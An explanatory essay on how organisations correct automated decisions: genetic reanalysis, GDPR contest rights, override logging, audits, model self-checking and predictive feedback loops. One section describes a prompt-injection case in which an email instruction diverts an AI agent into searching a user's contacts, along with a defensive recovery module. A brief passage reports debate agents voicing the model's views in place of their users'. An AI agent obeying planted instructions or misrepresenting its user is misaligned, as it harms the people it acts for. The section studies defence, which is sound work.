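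Some commercial laboratories have begun to reanalyse earlier results without being asked. Ambry Genetics includes this in its new genome test and says its reanalysis programme has changed 5% of negative or uncertain results to positive.

### When a decision should stay closed

Reopening a past decision can also take away a person's diagnosis. Sentell and Zawati cite a study of an inherited heart disease in which 10% of patients lost their diagnosis after researchers reassessed their variants. Among more than 1.9 million people tested for hereditary cancer, most reclassifications were downgrades. Talos can't find such errors when a laboratory runs it only on undiagnosed patients. Watts and Newson would prioritize rechecking the pathogenic results most likely to be wrong.

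Downgrading a medical finding may distress patients, but they are usually better off knowing. A false diagnosis can lead to needless treatment and stop doctors from looking for the real cause. It makes sense to reopen a finding in either direction as long as anyone still relies on it.

A finding may still need correcting even when the action based on it cannot be reversed. Suppose a woman has her ovaries removed because of a variant that later proves harmless. Her sister may be considering the same operation, so the laboratory should still correct the result. A case can also be worth reopening after the patient has died. Over half of the cases in the o3 study were sudden unexpected deaths in children, where a diagnosis can show whether brothers and sisters are at risk. After the new Talos diagnoses, more than 50 relatives had further tests.

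When a lender adopts a new model, it should normally leave past loan approvals in place, even if the new model would refuse those loans, unless the borrower obtained the loan by fraud. The borrower has probably already spent the money, and if the lender reopened approvals after every update, borrowers could not rely on any approval when making plans. Past refusals are better candidates for review, because an applicant who was wrongly refused usually benefits from a second look.

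Corrections are hardest when helping one person harms another. When the US transplant network restored waiting time to candidates whom the old kidney formula had disadvantaged, other candidates on the same list moved down relative to them. The correction was still justified, because part of the others' advantage came from the faulty formula. But the network could not take back kidneys that had already been transplanted, which is a good reason to make such corrections quickly.

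### The right to contest an automated decision

EU law gives people a limited right to have some decisions reopened. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, people have a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

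Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* quotes, an organisation that bases an automated decision on a contract or on consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain its own safeguards. The Irish Data Protection Commission's summary, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, says only that safeguards "may include" human intervention, but the regulation requires it for decisions based on a contract or consent.

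Article 22 would normally cover an online lender's automatic refusal of an applicant, but it would not cover a Talos result, because experts and doctors decide what the result means. Human approval is not always enough to avoid the article, though. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

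Article 22 gives people a right to challenge a decision, but it doesn't guarantee that a challenge will succeed or require a lender that discovers a fault in its model to find the people it wrongly refused. It has the same weakness as requested review in Boston, since people who don't know that a decision was wrong are unlikely to challenge it. Bayamlioğlu, in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, argues that the right has concrete implications for transparency. An applicant can hardly dispute a refusal without knowing its basis, so a lender needs to keep the inputs, the model version and the reasons for each decision.

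The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on October 21, 2026. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position, and the Council and Parliament still had to agree on a final text with the Commission.

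## Collecting corrections and checking them

When an applicant successfully contests a loan refusal, the lender corrects one decision, but the same fault may have affected hundreds of other applicants. Some objections are also mistaken. An organisation that wants to learn from corrections has to check each one, and find out how many other decisions have the same fault, before it changes a rule or model that affects everybody.

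### One correction, from flag to model change

Suppose a clinic's decision-support system suggests ibuprofen for a patient with back pain. The doctor knows that the patient has kidney disease, which makes ibuprofen risky, so she prescribes something else and flags the suggestion. Two colleagues examine the case separately, and both conclude that the suggestion was wrong. They trace the error to March, when the laboratory gave its kidney test a new code and the system began treating the result as missing.

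The clinic withdraws the suggestion from the patient's record so that nobody acts on it later. Staff then search for everyone else whose kidney result arrived under the new code, because some of those patients may be taking ibuprofen now. The clinic decides what to change in the software only after this search. The right change here is to make the data feed recognise the new code. If the clinic had retrained the model on the doctor's correction, the model might have learned to avoid ibuprofen for back pain, and the kidney results would still be missing.

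| Stage | What to log |
|---|---|
| Output | The inputs as the system received them, the model version, the alert threshold, and the exact score or text on the screen |
| Flag | Who objected and when, what they did instead, their reason, and whether they had formed a view before seeing the output |
| Adjudication | Each reviewer's separate verdict and evidence, the final verdict, and the cause of the problem (input, model, rule, display, or a mistaken objection) |
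| Repair | The old and new versions of the decision, anything people had already done because of the old one, and who has been told |
| Search for similar cases | The search criteria, the number of matches, and what happened to each |
| Change to a rule or model | The corrections behind it, the cases kept aside for testing, and who approved it |

Storing the inputs as the system received them is easy to neglect. If the clinic had kept only the patient's chart, the reviewers would have seen the kidney result there but could not have known that the system never used it.

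*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes how doctors adjudicated apparent treatment failures in a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. Two doctors judged each case independently and discussed any disagreement. If they still could not agree, a third doctor decided. None of the doctors knew whether the patient's clinician had used the AI system, and they could not see its advice.

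### Why an override is not a label

People who override a system are often wrong, which is a problem when their overrides are used as training data. Overrides are attractive for this purpose because they take no extra work to collect and arrive immediately, while a true outcome can take weeks. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI model's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. They rejected the model's answer 104 times, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those cases. Retraining the model on these overrides would have taught it 71 wrong diagnoses. Professors and senior residents were right in 25 of their 56 rejections (45%) and junior residents in 8 of 48 (17%).

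The Kenyan trial supports the same conclusion. Its software, built on GPT-4o, read each record as the clinician filled it in and showed a red alert for critical concerns. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. They considered it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians completely ignored the advice in 232 cases. Even if those included all 42 alerts with bad advice, clinicians still ignored advice that the experts did not consider bad in the other 190 (82%). These ratings are expert opinions based on records and do not measure harm. Treatment failed about equally often with and without the software, and the trial found no significant effect.

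How much an override reveals depends on how often the system is wrong. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 68 health professionals, mostly nurses, a series of fictional cases with AI recommendations. The participants rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and 16% of the correct ones. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, then:

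share of overrides that catch a real error = 0.50 × e ÷ (0.50 × e + 0.16 × (1 − e))

In the experiment, just over half of the recommendations were wrong, and 77% of the rejections caught a real error. If the same people used a system that was wrong 5% of the time, only about 14% of their rejections would catch one. As a system improves, rejections therefore become less reliable as labels, unless its users also get better at telling good advice from bad.

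Sometimes the person knows something that the system does not take into account. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of drugs such as ibuprofen. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had been given such a drug before, but only 4% of the rest. Many probably reasoned that the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. Whether or not they were right about the risk, a developer can hardly interpret the override without knowing about the earlier prescription. The department also matters, since emergency staff overrode 4% of the warnings and rheumatologists 57%.

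Doctors may also override an alert without disagreeing with it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those cases (88%), the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They said they would order a different dose in only 11 cases. Some added comments that the alert disrupted their work or that another doctor should deal with it. A busy clinician may dismiss an alert just to get back to the patient, as the Michigan nurses might have done with their many sepsis alerts.

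An alert can also give sound advice at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a new patient's home medicines. It appeared whenever a doctor opened the medicines list before the pharmacist had finished with it. The overrides of that reminder were a reason to fix its trigger but gave no evidence about the medicines.

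A short list of reasons on the override screen would separate most of these cases if it included "I will check first" and "not my patient". Waiting for the outcome often does not help, because the override changes the treatment and therefore the outcome.

### Reviewers who accept wrong advice

An accepted recommendation is no more reliable as a label than a rejected one. Choudhury and colleagues' participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been right and lost points for a bad choice. The study was artificial, since participants came from a paid survey panel whose credentials nobody checked, and most were nurses judging diagnoses that a doctor would normally make. The 50% figure should not be applied to a real clinic, but the study does show that frequent feedback does not reliably prevent people from accepting wrong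 recommendations.

The results of the ear study were more favourable. After seeing the AI's answer, clinicians corrected 384 of their own errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first answer, so wrong AI advice could explain at most 13.

Showing reviewers a model's reasoning may not protect them from its biased answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased answer from a language model often left their own answer unchanged or made it worse, and showing them the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimate of the effect's size is extremely uncertain.

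In both this study and Choudhury's, people distinguished good advice from bad better in their ratings than in their decisions. The physicians tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, and the nurses trusted wrong recommendations 0.8 points less than correct ones on a seven-point scale. A system that records how sure people are of each choice, as well as the choice itself, could therefore send doubtful acceptances to a second reviewer.

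Regulators rely heavily on clinicians to approve AI outputs. BMJ Future Health (2026) calls this a fragile assumption, because clinicians already care for patients at the limits of their time and attention. It seems safer to use clinicians' reactions to find cases worth checking, and to leave the judgment to reviewers who have time and have not yet seen the system's answer.

### Errors among the outputs nobody flags

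User feedback also covers only part of what a system produces. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a report by the US standards institute NIST, which found that feedback is often biased or provides too little data to evaluate a system.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs in a month. Users flag 100 of them, and reviewers find that 30 of these are wrong. Another 20 of the 900 unflagged outputs are also wrong, so the true error rate is 5%. Reviewers who check only the flagged outputs would estimate the rate at 3% if they assumed that all the others were correct, or at 30% if they assumed that the flagged ones were typical.

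A random audit of 90 of the 900 unflagged outputs would find two errors on average. The audit covers a tenth of these outputs, so each error found represents ten among the 900.

| | Outputs | Reviewed | Errors found | Each represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 90 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 | 32 | | 50 |

Without the weights, 32 errors in 190 reviewed outputs would give a misleading error rate of 17%. The log therefore has to record whether a reviewer saw each case because of a flag or the audit.

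A single audit of this size gives only a rough estimate. It has a 12% chance of finding no errors, and if it finds exactly two, the 95% confidence interval for the number of errors among the 900 is 3 to 67. If the error rate stayed the same, twelve monthly audits would find about 24 errors, which would narrow the interval to 13 to 30 errors a month.

The audit is worth doing because it counts the errors that users miss and shows what they look like, although it is an inefficient way to catch errors. It finds one in every 45 outputs, while the flags find one in every three or four. Many of the missed errors are probably omissions. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that 76.6% of the severely harmful errors in an evaluation of medical advice were failures to recommend something important, such as a critical test. A doctor can see a wrong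 drug on the screen, but has to think of a missing test unprompted. The Kenyan review of advice has a similar gap. Its experts examined only red alerts, so we can't tell from it how often the software gave a green light to a record that contained a serious mistake.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they judged as Choudhury's participants did, they would catch one of the two real errors and also object to about 14 of the 88 sound outputs. Multiplying those 15 objections by ten would give an estimate of 150 unflagged errors when there are 20. Adjudicating every objection removes most of the false ones. To catch more of the real errors, auditors can answer each case themselves before looking at the system's answer.

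### Corrections that stop at one case

Even a well-designed correction process achieves little if few people use it. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps a profile of the user's views, and can then join debates and write opinions without asking again. Users can edit or withdraw anything written in their name, and a weekly email shows them the recent action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only 8 had revised one.

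There is some reason to doubt that the other 83 were satisfied. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same four words. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were also more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic. This suggests that some of them expressed the language model's usual position more than the user's. Low and colleagues did not measure how many opinions were wrong, so the revision rate shows that people seldom make corrections, but not how many corrections were needed.

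When users did make a correction, it usually updated their profile and so affected the agent's later opinions, but it did not change earlier opinions based on the same mistake. The site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 per agent, so a typical user who found a mistake in their profile would have to check around 15 old opinions by hand, and more as the agent did more for them.

The site also cannot tell whether a user is correcting the agent or has changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking. The answer shows whether the old opinions were wrong from the start or were accurate when the agent wrote them.

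To spread a correction automatically, software needs a record of what each output relied on. Low and colleagues propose splitting the profile into separate items and linking each item to the opinions it shaped. The clinic in the ibuprofen example could do the same with its laboratory codes. A search for the shared cause would find every patient with a missing kidney result, whatever their complaint, whereas a search for similar patients would return other people with back pain, most of whom received good advice. If nobody knows the cause yet, a similarity search can still find a few more examples to help identify it.

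### Oversight after launch

Few hospitals have published how they collect corrections once a system is in use. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the studies had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. The finding is hard to check because Yesil does not name the review, and papers about launching a system may leave out oversight arrangements that do exist.

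Other reviews suggest the gap may be real. Evans (2026) examined 32 frameworks for decision-support systems and found no suggestion in any of them to involve clinicians in monitoring after launch. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found limited direct evidence about monitoring live systems.

Some services have such a process. Dr Luckraj, a former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia, told Pulse+IT that feedback from clinicians' overrides was one of the most valuable safeguards in an AI triage service. *Healthcare AI governance needs post launch control* recommends giving each AI tool a named owner who follows up concerns, and giving clinicians a visible way to raise them. These measures require few resources, and without an owner nobody would read the log described above.

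The EU will legally require human oversight of high-risk AI. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, recommends structured override procedures and supervisors with the authority to switch a system off. The legal duties apply to most AI medical devices only from August 2, 2028, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

### Checking a language model's work

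Language models can check their own outputs at far lower cost than a human reviewer. In Reflexion, a 2023 method, an agent critiques its last attempt and uses the critique as a hint for the next one. The weakness is that the critique comes from the same training as the mistake, and often from the same text. Repeating the question also does little to show which answers are correct. Guan and colleagues cite an older study in which GPT-4 answered a radiology exam twice, several months apart, and changed 25.5% of its answers. At least one of the two answers must be wrong when they differ, but the change doesn't show which, and both may be wrong even when they match.

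Like any reconsideration, self-checking is also risky for a model that is usually right, because most of the answers it might change are already correct. Comments from users do not remove this risk, and a model that accepts corrections in conversation in effect skips adjudication. As the title of *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) indicates, a doctor's view can improve a model's answer or make it worse.

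An outside check adds information that does not depend on the model's answer. A program can recalculate a dose, run tests on a piece of code or look up an allergy in the patient's record. A laboratory can also check an answer, as when further sequencing confirmed o3's suggestion that a piece of chromosome 22 was missing. Tang and Lin's models likewise abandoned far fewer correct answers when told to revise only if the source text supported the change.

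Outside checks can also fail. Software tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and a record may be wrong. Habermolt's weekly email relies on comparing the agent's actions with the stored profile, so an opinion that repeats a mistake in the profile will look correct. A second language model used as a judge is only partly an outside check, since it may miss the same errors as the first.

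### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

Checking is harder when a language model acts as an agent, because an error in its final answer may come from a mistake many steps earlier. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) built a separate module that works backwards to find that mistake. They call an agent's departure from its task "behavioral drift", which is unrelated to drift in data.

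Suppose a user asks an agent to work out who owes what for a dinner. At step 5 the agent opens an email that contains a planted instruction, and at steps 6 and 7 it starts searching the user's contacts for no good reason. The module then works as follows:

1. A detector outside the module names a suspect step, here step 7.
2. The module compares that step with the user's request and judges whether it belongs to the task.
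3. If it does not, the module lists what the agent read and what it changed, such as a payment or a deleted message. It looks up the documentation of the apps involved to see which changes can be undone.
4. The module moves back one step and repeats the process until it has found several sound steps in a row, here steps 5, 4 and 3.
5. If the agent only read things after going wrong, the module deletes the conversation from the first bad step onwards, and the agent continues from there. If the agent changed anything, the module stops and sends a report to a human.

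The module looks for several sound steps because an agent can briefly return to its task and then leave it again. It involves a human because deleting part of a conversation does not reverse a payment. It also adds a warning to ignore the planted email, because the agent will probably read the email again if it is still in the inbox.

El Hamraoui and colleagues tested the module on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for email, payments and music. They compared a 2-billion-parameter model trained for this job with the agent's own, larger model doing the same job. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

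| | GPT-4o agent, planted text removed by the restore | GPT-4o agent, planted text still there | GPT-4o-mini agent, planted text still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted instruction | 35.3% | 42.5% | 20.0% |
| Planted instruction, no recovery | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recovery by the small trained model | 27.5% | 35.0% | 7.5% |
| Recovery by the agent's own model | 32.5% | 45.0% | 12.5% |

One task equals 2.5 percentage points, so most of the gaps between the two recovery models are only a few tasks, and the 45.0% that exceeds the undisturbed result is probably due to chance. The contrast with no recovery is much clearer. GPT-4o completed no tasks after following the planted instruction, but it recovered most of the lost tasks when it examined the steps one at a time from outside. The detector helped by identifying where to start. The small model completed no tasks before its training. GPT-4o-mini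 gained less from the module, mainly because it often failed to use the warning after a restart.

The planted tasks only read data, so the tests leave out the most dangerous cases and do not show whether the module would reliably hand over to a human after an unwanted payment. The module also inspects only the suspect step and earlier ones. If the detector pointed to step 6 and the agent had sent money at step 7, the payment would not appear in the report. An operator could prevent this by always starting the inspection from the agent's latest step.

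The module currently sends every change to a human, including those an app could easily undo. An agent that books, pays and sends messages all day would produce many such reports, and the people who read them could tire of them as clinicians tire of alerts. El Hamraoui and colleagues plan to let the module undo reversible changes itself. To do this, it must correctly tell reversible changes from irreversible ones, the skill that improved least in the small model's training. Another language model scored that skill, and it might not notice an invented undo command. Running the proposed command in a copy of the app first would be a better check.

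## When the advice changes the outcomes it learns from

People act on a model's advice, and what they do affects the outcomes later used to retrain it. This happens even when the outcome is a fact, such as a death or a missed payment, rather than a reviewer's judgment, which can be wrong. A hospital that retrains its sepsis model on last year's patients, for example, is partly training it on the results of last year's alerts.

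### A retraining loop in one group of patients

Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive at a hospital with the same readings, and 40% of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. The hospital's model has learned this from old records and flags anyone with a predicted risk of 30% or more. Doctors treat the flagged patients early, which halves their risk, so 200 of the 1,000 develop sepsis.

The hospital then retrains the model on that year's records, in which the sepsis rate is 20%. The new model therefore predicts 20%, which puts the patients below the threshold, so nobody treats them early. The rate returns to 40%, and after the next retraining the patients are above the threshold again.

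| Year | Predicted risk | Treated early? | Cases of sepsis per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 400 |

From year 2 on, each version fits its training data exactly and is wrong by 20 percentage points in the year doctors use it. The errors in years 1 and 2 would score the same on an accuracy check, but the overestimate in year 1 does no harm, while the underestimate in year 2 leads to 200 extra cases of sepsis.

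Training on all past years instead of only the latest one doesn't solve the problem. The predicted risk eventually settles near 30%, and small movements around the threshold still leave the patients untreated in about half of the years.

### Models that influence their own data

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe such loops mathematically. They call a prediction performative if people act on it in ways that change the outcome it predicts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that inputs and outcomes come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. In the sepsis example, D(θ) has a sepsis rate of 20% if the model predicts 30% or more, and 40% if it predicts less.

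Retraining then means repeatedly choosing the model that best fits the data produced by the previous one:

θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average prediction error on D(θ(current))

A model is at a stable point if it is already the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The sepsis example has no stable point, because predictions of 30% or more lead to a rate of 20% and lower predictions lead to a rate of 40%.

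Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if:

ε × β ÷ γ < 1

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far the distribution can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
- β limits how fast the slope of the error function can change when the data or the parameters change.
- γ measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values.

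Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle.

A hard threshold violates the condition, because moving a prediction from 29.9% to 30.1% halves the sepsis rate, and no finite ε can bound such a jump. A gradual response can satisfy it. Suppose doctors treat a share of patients equal to the predicted risk. If the prediction is 40%, they treat 40% of patients, and the sepsis rate becomes 0.4 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 32%. Further retraining moves the rate to 33.6%, then 33.3%, where it stays. For squared error β/γ is 1, and ε is 0.2 here, so each retraining shrinks the gap to the final rate to a fifth of its previous size.

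### Why a stable model can be a poor one

At the stable point of 33.3%, the model is perfectly calibrated. But doctors treat only a third of the patients, and 333 of the 1,000 develop sepsis, compared with 200 if everyone were treated. Retraining makes the prediction match the sepsis rate that results from using it, but isn't designed to lower that rate.

The stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one either. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In a similar lending example, suppose borrowers would default 70% of the time if the bank predicted 50%, and each additional point of predicted risk raised their true risk by 0.2 points, perhaps because the bank would charge them more interest. The stable prediction is 75%, which matches the resulting default rate. A prediction of 83% produces a default rate of only 77%, but its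 average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict.

A bank that minimised prediction error alone would therefore overstate the risk and cause extra defaults. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable and the most accurate models are close together when the model only weakly affects the data. This is reassuring about accuracy but does not show that either model is good for the borrowers.

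### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions

Acting on the sepsis prediction prevents the predicted outcome, so the prediction is self-defeating. The bank's prediction is self-fulfilling because acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives a hospital example of each. A high predicted risk of readmission can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, while a high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

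*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how a self-fulfilling prediction can become entrenched. In its hypothetical case, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses them ECMO, they die, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's data would never show it.

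A self-defeating prediction leaves a visible discrepancy between the prediction and the outcome. If a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure and doctors prevent it with fluids and hydrocortisone, the model appears to overestimate the risk. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that models paired with the most successful treatments may therefore look the least accurate. A self-fulfilling prediction is more dangerous because the error makes the model look accurate, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

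Even a visible discrepancy can be hard to interpret. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) reports that readmissions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center may have begun to fall below a model's predictions in the final year of monitoring. The hospital might have become better at preventing readmissions, or the model might have lost its calibration. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow the advice. If clinicians usually follow it, an apparent loss of accuracy may be a sign that the advice is working.

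People can also change a model's inputs on purpose. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who exaggerates symptoms at discharge to qualify for extra follow-up care. Recommendations can change what people want, so their later choices are doubtful evidence of whether the advice was good.

### Selective labels

Sometimes a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its main example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have missed the trial or committed another crime, the outcomes that bail risk tools are designed to predict.

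The selective labels problem arises when earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on those outcomes estimates something different from what was intended. For example, a lender wants to know how likely any applicant is to default, but the model estimates how often applicants default when a loan officer has chosen to approve them.

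Suppose 100 applicants have identical files. A loan officer meets them, approves 60, and six of those default. A model trained on the approved loans learns a default rate of 10%. But any number of the 40 refused applicants might have defaulted if approved, so the true rate for all 100 lies between 6% and 46%. If the refused applicants were at least as risky as the approved ones, the lower limit rises to 10%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops more refined limits of this kind.

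The range is wide because the officer saw something in the meetings that isn't in the files. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single answer only under two assumptions. The recorded data must account for any link between who was selected and how they would have turned out, and every kind of person must have had some chance of selection. The law can make the second assumption false. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no outcomes to learn from.

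### The policing urn

Selective labels create a feedback loop when a model's output determines where people look next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* with an urn of red and black balls. One officer covers two areas, A (red) and B (black). Each morning the officer draws a ball, returns it to the urn, and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

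When both areas have the same crime rate, the urn never reliably learns this. The share of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the balls the urn started with. When A has a crime rate of 10% and B has 11%, Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn eventually sends every patrol to B. The reason is that B's share of new balls always exceeds its share of the old ones:

B's share of new balls = (B's balls × 0.11) ÷ (A's balls × 0.10 + B's balls × 0.11)

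From an even start, B receives 52.4% of the new balls. Once B has 52.4% of all the balls, it receives 54.8% of the next ones, and so on.

This result is less alarming than it sounds because the basic urn changes extremely slowly when the rates are so close. On the average path, B would need about 31 billion times its original number of balls before it received 90% of the patrols. The feedback loop is much faster if the rates differ more and the software gives less weight to old incidents.

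Ensign and colleagues simulated such a case with data from Oakland, California. The two areas with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls in the urn, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in the simulation it eventually received all of them. When crimes reported by residents counted equally with those discovered by police, the error shrank but remained.

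The proposed correction discards records in proportion to patrols. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%, and the officer spends 90 days in A and 10 in B, discovering nine crimes in A and one in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves an average of 0.9 records in each area, which correctly shows equal rates. With this correction, the simulated urns approached the right shares. So did simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, although their results still varied a lot.

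The correction discards most of the data, and it cannot help with an area that police never visit. It also assumes that a patrol discovers crime at the true local rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and that the correction might not work without this assumption. Their evidence comes from simulations, so it shows how a runaway loop can form but not how often one has formed in real police forces.

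### The Mount Sinai simulation

Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a simulation, published in 2023, in which Vaid and colleagues measured similar effects using data from 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care, and the researchers simulated what would happen if doctors acted on the predictions.

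ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports the results for three scenarios:

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a new mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
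| A hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model leaves unflagged. A model that starts with a specificity of 80% gives 200 false alarms per 1,000 patients who would survive. A relative loss in specificity of 9% raises that to 272, and one of 39% raises it to 512.

In the first scenario, the records include very ill patients who survived because doctors acted on the model's warning. The retrained model learns that patients like them often survive, and becomes worse at identifying who is in danger. In the second scenario, replacing the model may not be enough. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the first model's success alters the data for any later mortality model. In the third, when a doctor acts on one model's warning, the other model's prediction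 goes out of date, and a new prediction needs fresh measurements.

These ranges show what could happen under the simulated conditions. A real hospital's loss would depend on how often its doctors act on the scores and how well the treatments work. The study is still a strong argument against retraining automatically on whatever the records contain.

### Logging who received treatment because of a score

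Vaid and colleagues recommend that health systems track which patients a model's predictions affect. ACP Internist adds that most of the proposed remedies depend on this information. A log can easily record the score, whether anyone saw it and what they did next, but it is harder to record whether a doctor treated the patient because of the score, since the doctor might have done so anyway.

With a log, the hospital could retrain only on untreated patients, but this can bring the loop back. Suppose half of the 1,000 flagged patients look ill at the bedside and have a 60% risk of sepsis without treatment, while the other half look well and have a 20% risk. The average is still 40%. Doctors treat 90% of those who look ill and 50% of those who look well. This leaves 50 untreated patients who look ill, of whom 30 develop sepsis, and 250 who look well, of whom 50 develop it. The rate among untreated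 patients is 80 in 300, or 27%, so the retrained model would again put everyone below the threshold.

### Randomised holdouts and their ethical cost

A randomised holdout avoids this bias. The hospital chooses some patients at random, hides their scores from the staff, and uses their outcomes to estimate patients' risk when staff don't have the model's advice. Doctors can still treat these patients on their own judgment.

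If nobody treats the held-out patients early, each has a 40% risk of sepsis instead of 20%. The table shows what the hospital would learn and how many extra cases it should expect.

| Patients held out | Extra cases of sepsis | 95% interval for the risk without advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 26% to 54% |
| 100 | 20 | 30% to 50% |
| 200 | 40 | 33% to 47% |
| 400 | 80 | 35% to 45% |

With 50 patients, the hospital couldn't be confident that the risk was above its 30% threshold. Holding out 200 patients a year would settle the question but cause 40 extra cases, fewer than the average of 100 a year caused by the retraining loop. But a hospital that left the model unchanged would have no extra cases as long as the underlying risk stayed at 40%. A holdout is therefore worth considering only if there is good reason to think the risk has changed, or if nobody knows whether the advice helps.

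That second reason matters most ethically. If doctors already know that early treatment halves the risk, it is hard to justify withholding a warning from a patient who could have benefited. But if the benefit is uncertain, patients who receive the advice are also taking a risk, and a holdout can show which group does better.

The hospital can reduce the harm by holding out only patients close to the threshold. If it chose the threshold sensibly, the benefits and drawbacks of treatment are nearly equal for these patients, so they lose little. But the hospital learns little from their outcomes about patients at much higher risk.

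A lender can create the equivalent of a holdout by approving a small random share of the applicants its model would refuse. It can then observe outcomes that would otherwise be missing because of selective labels, though it bears much of the cost. Borrowers who default also suffer, so the lender should keep these loans small.

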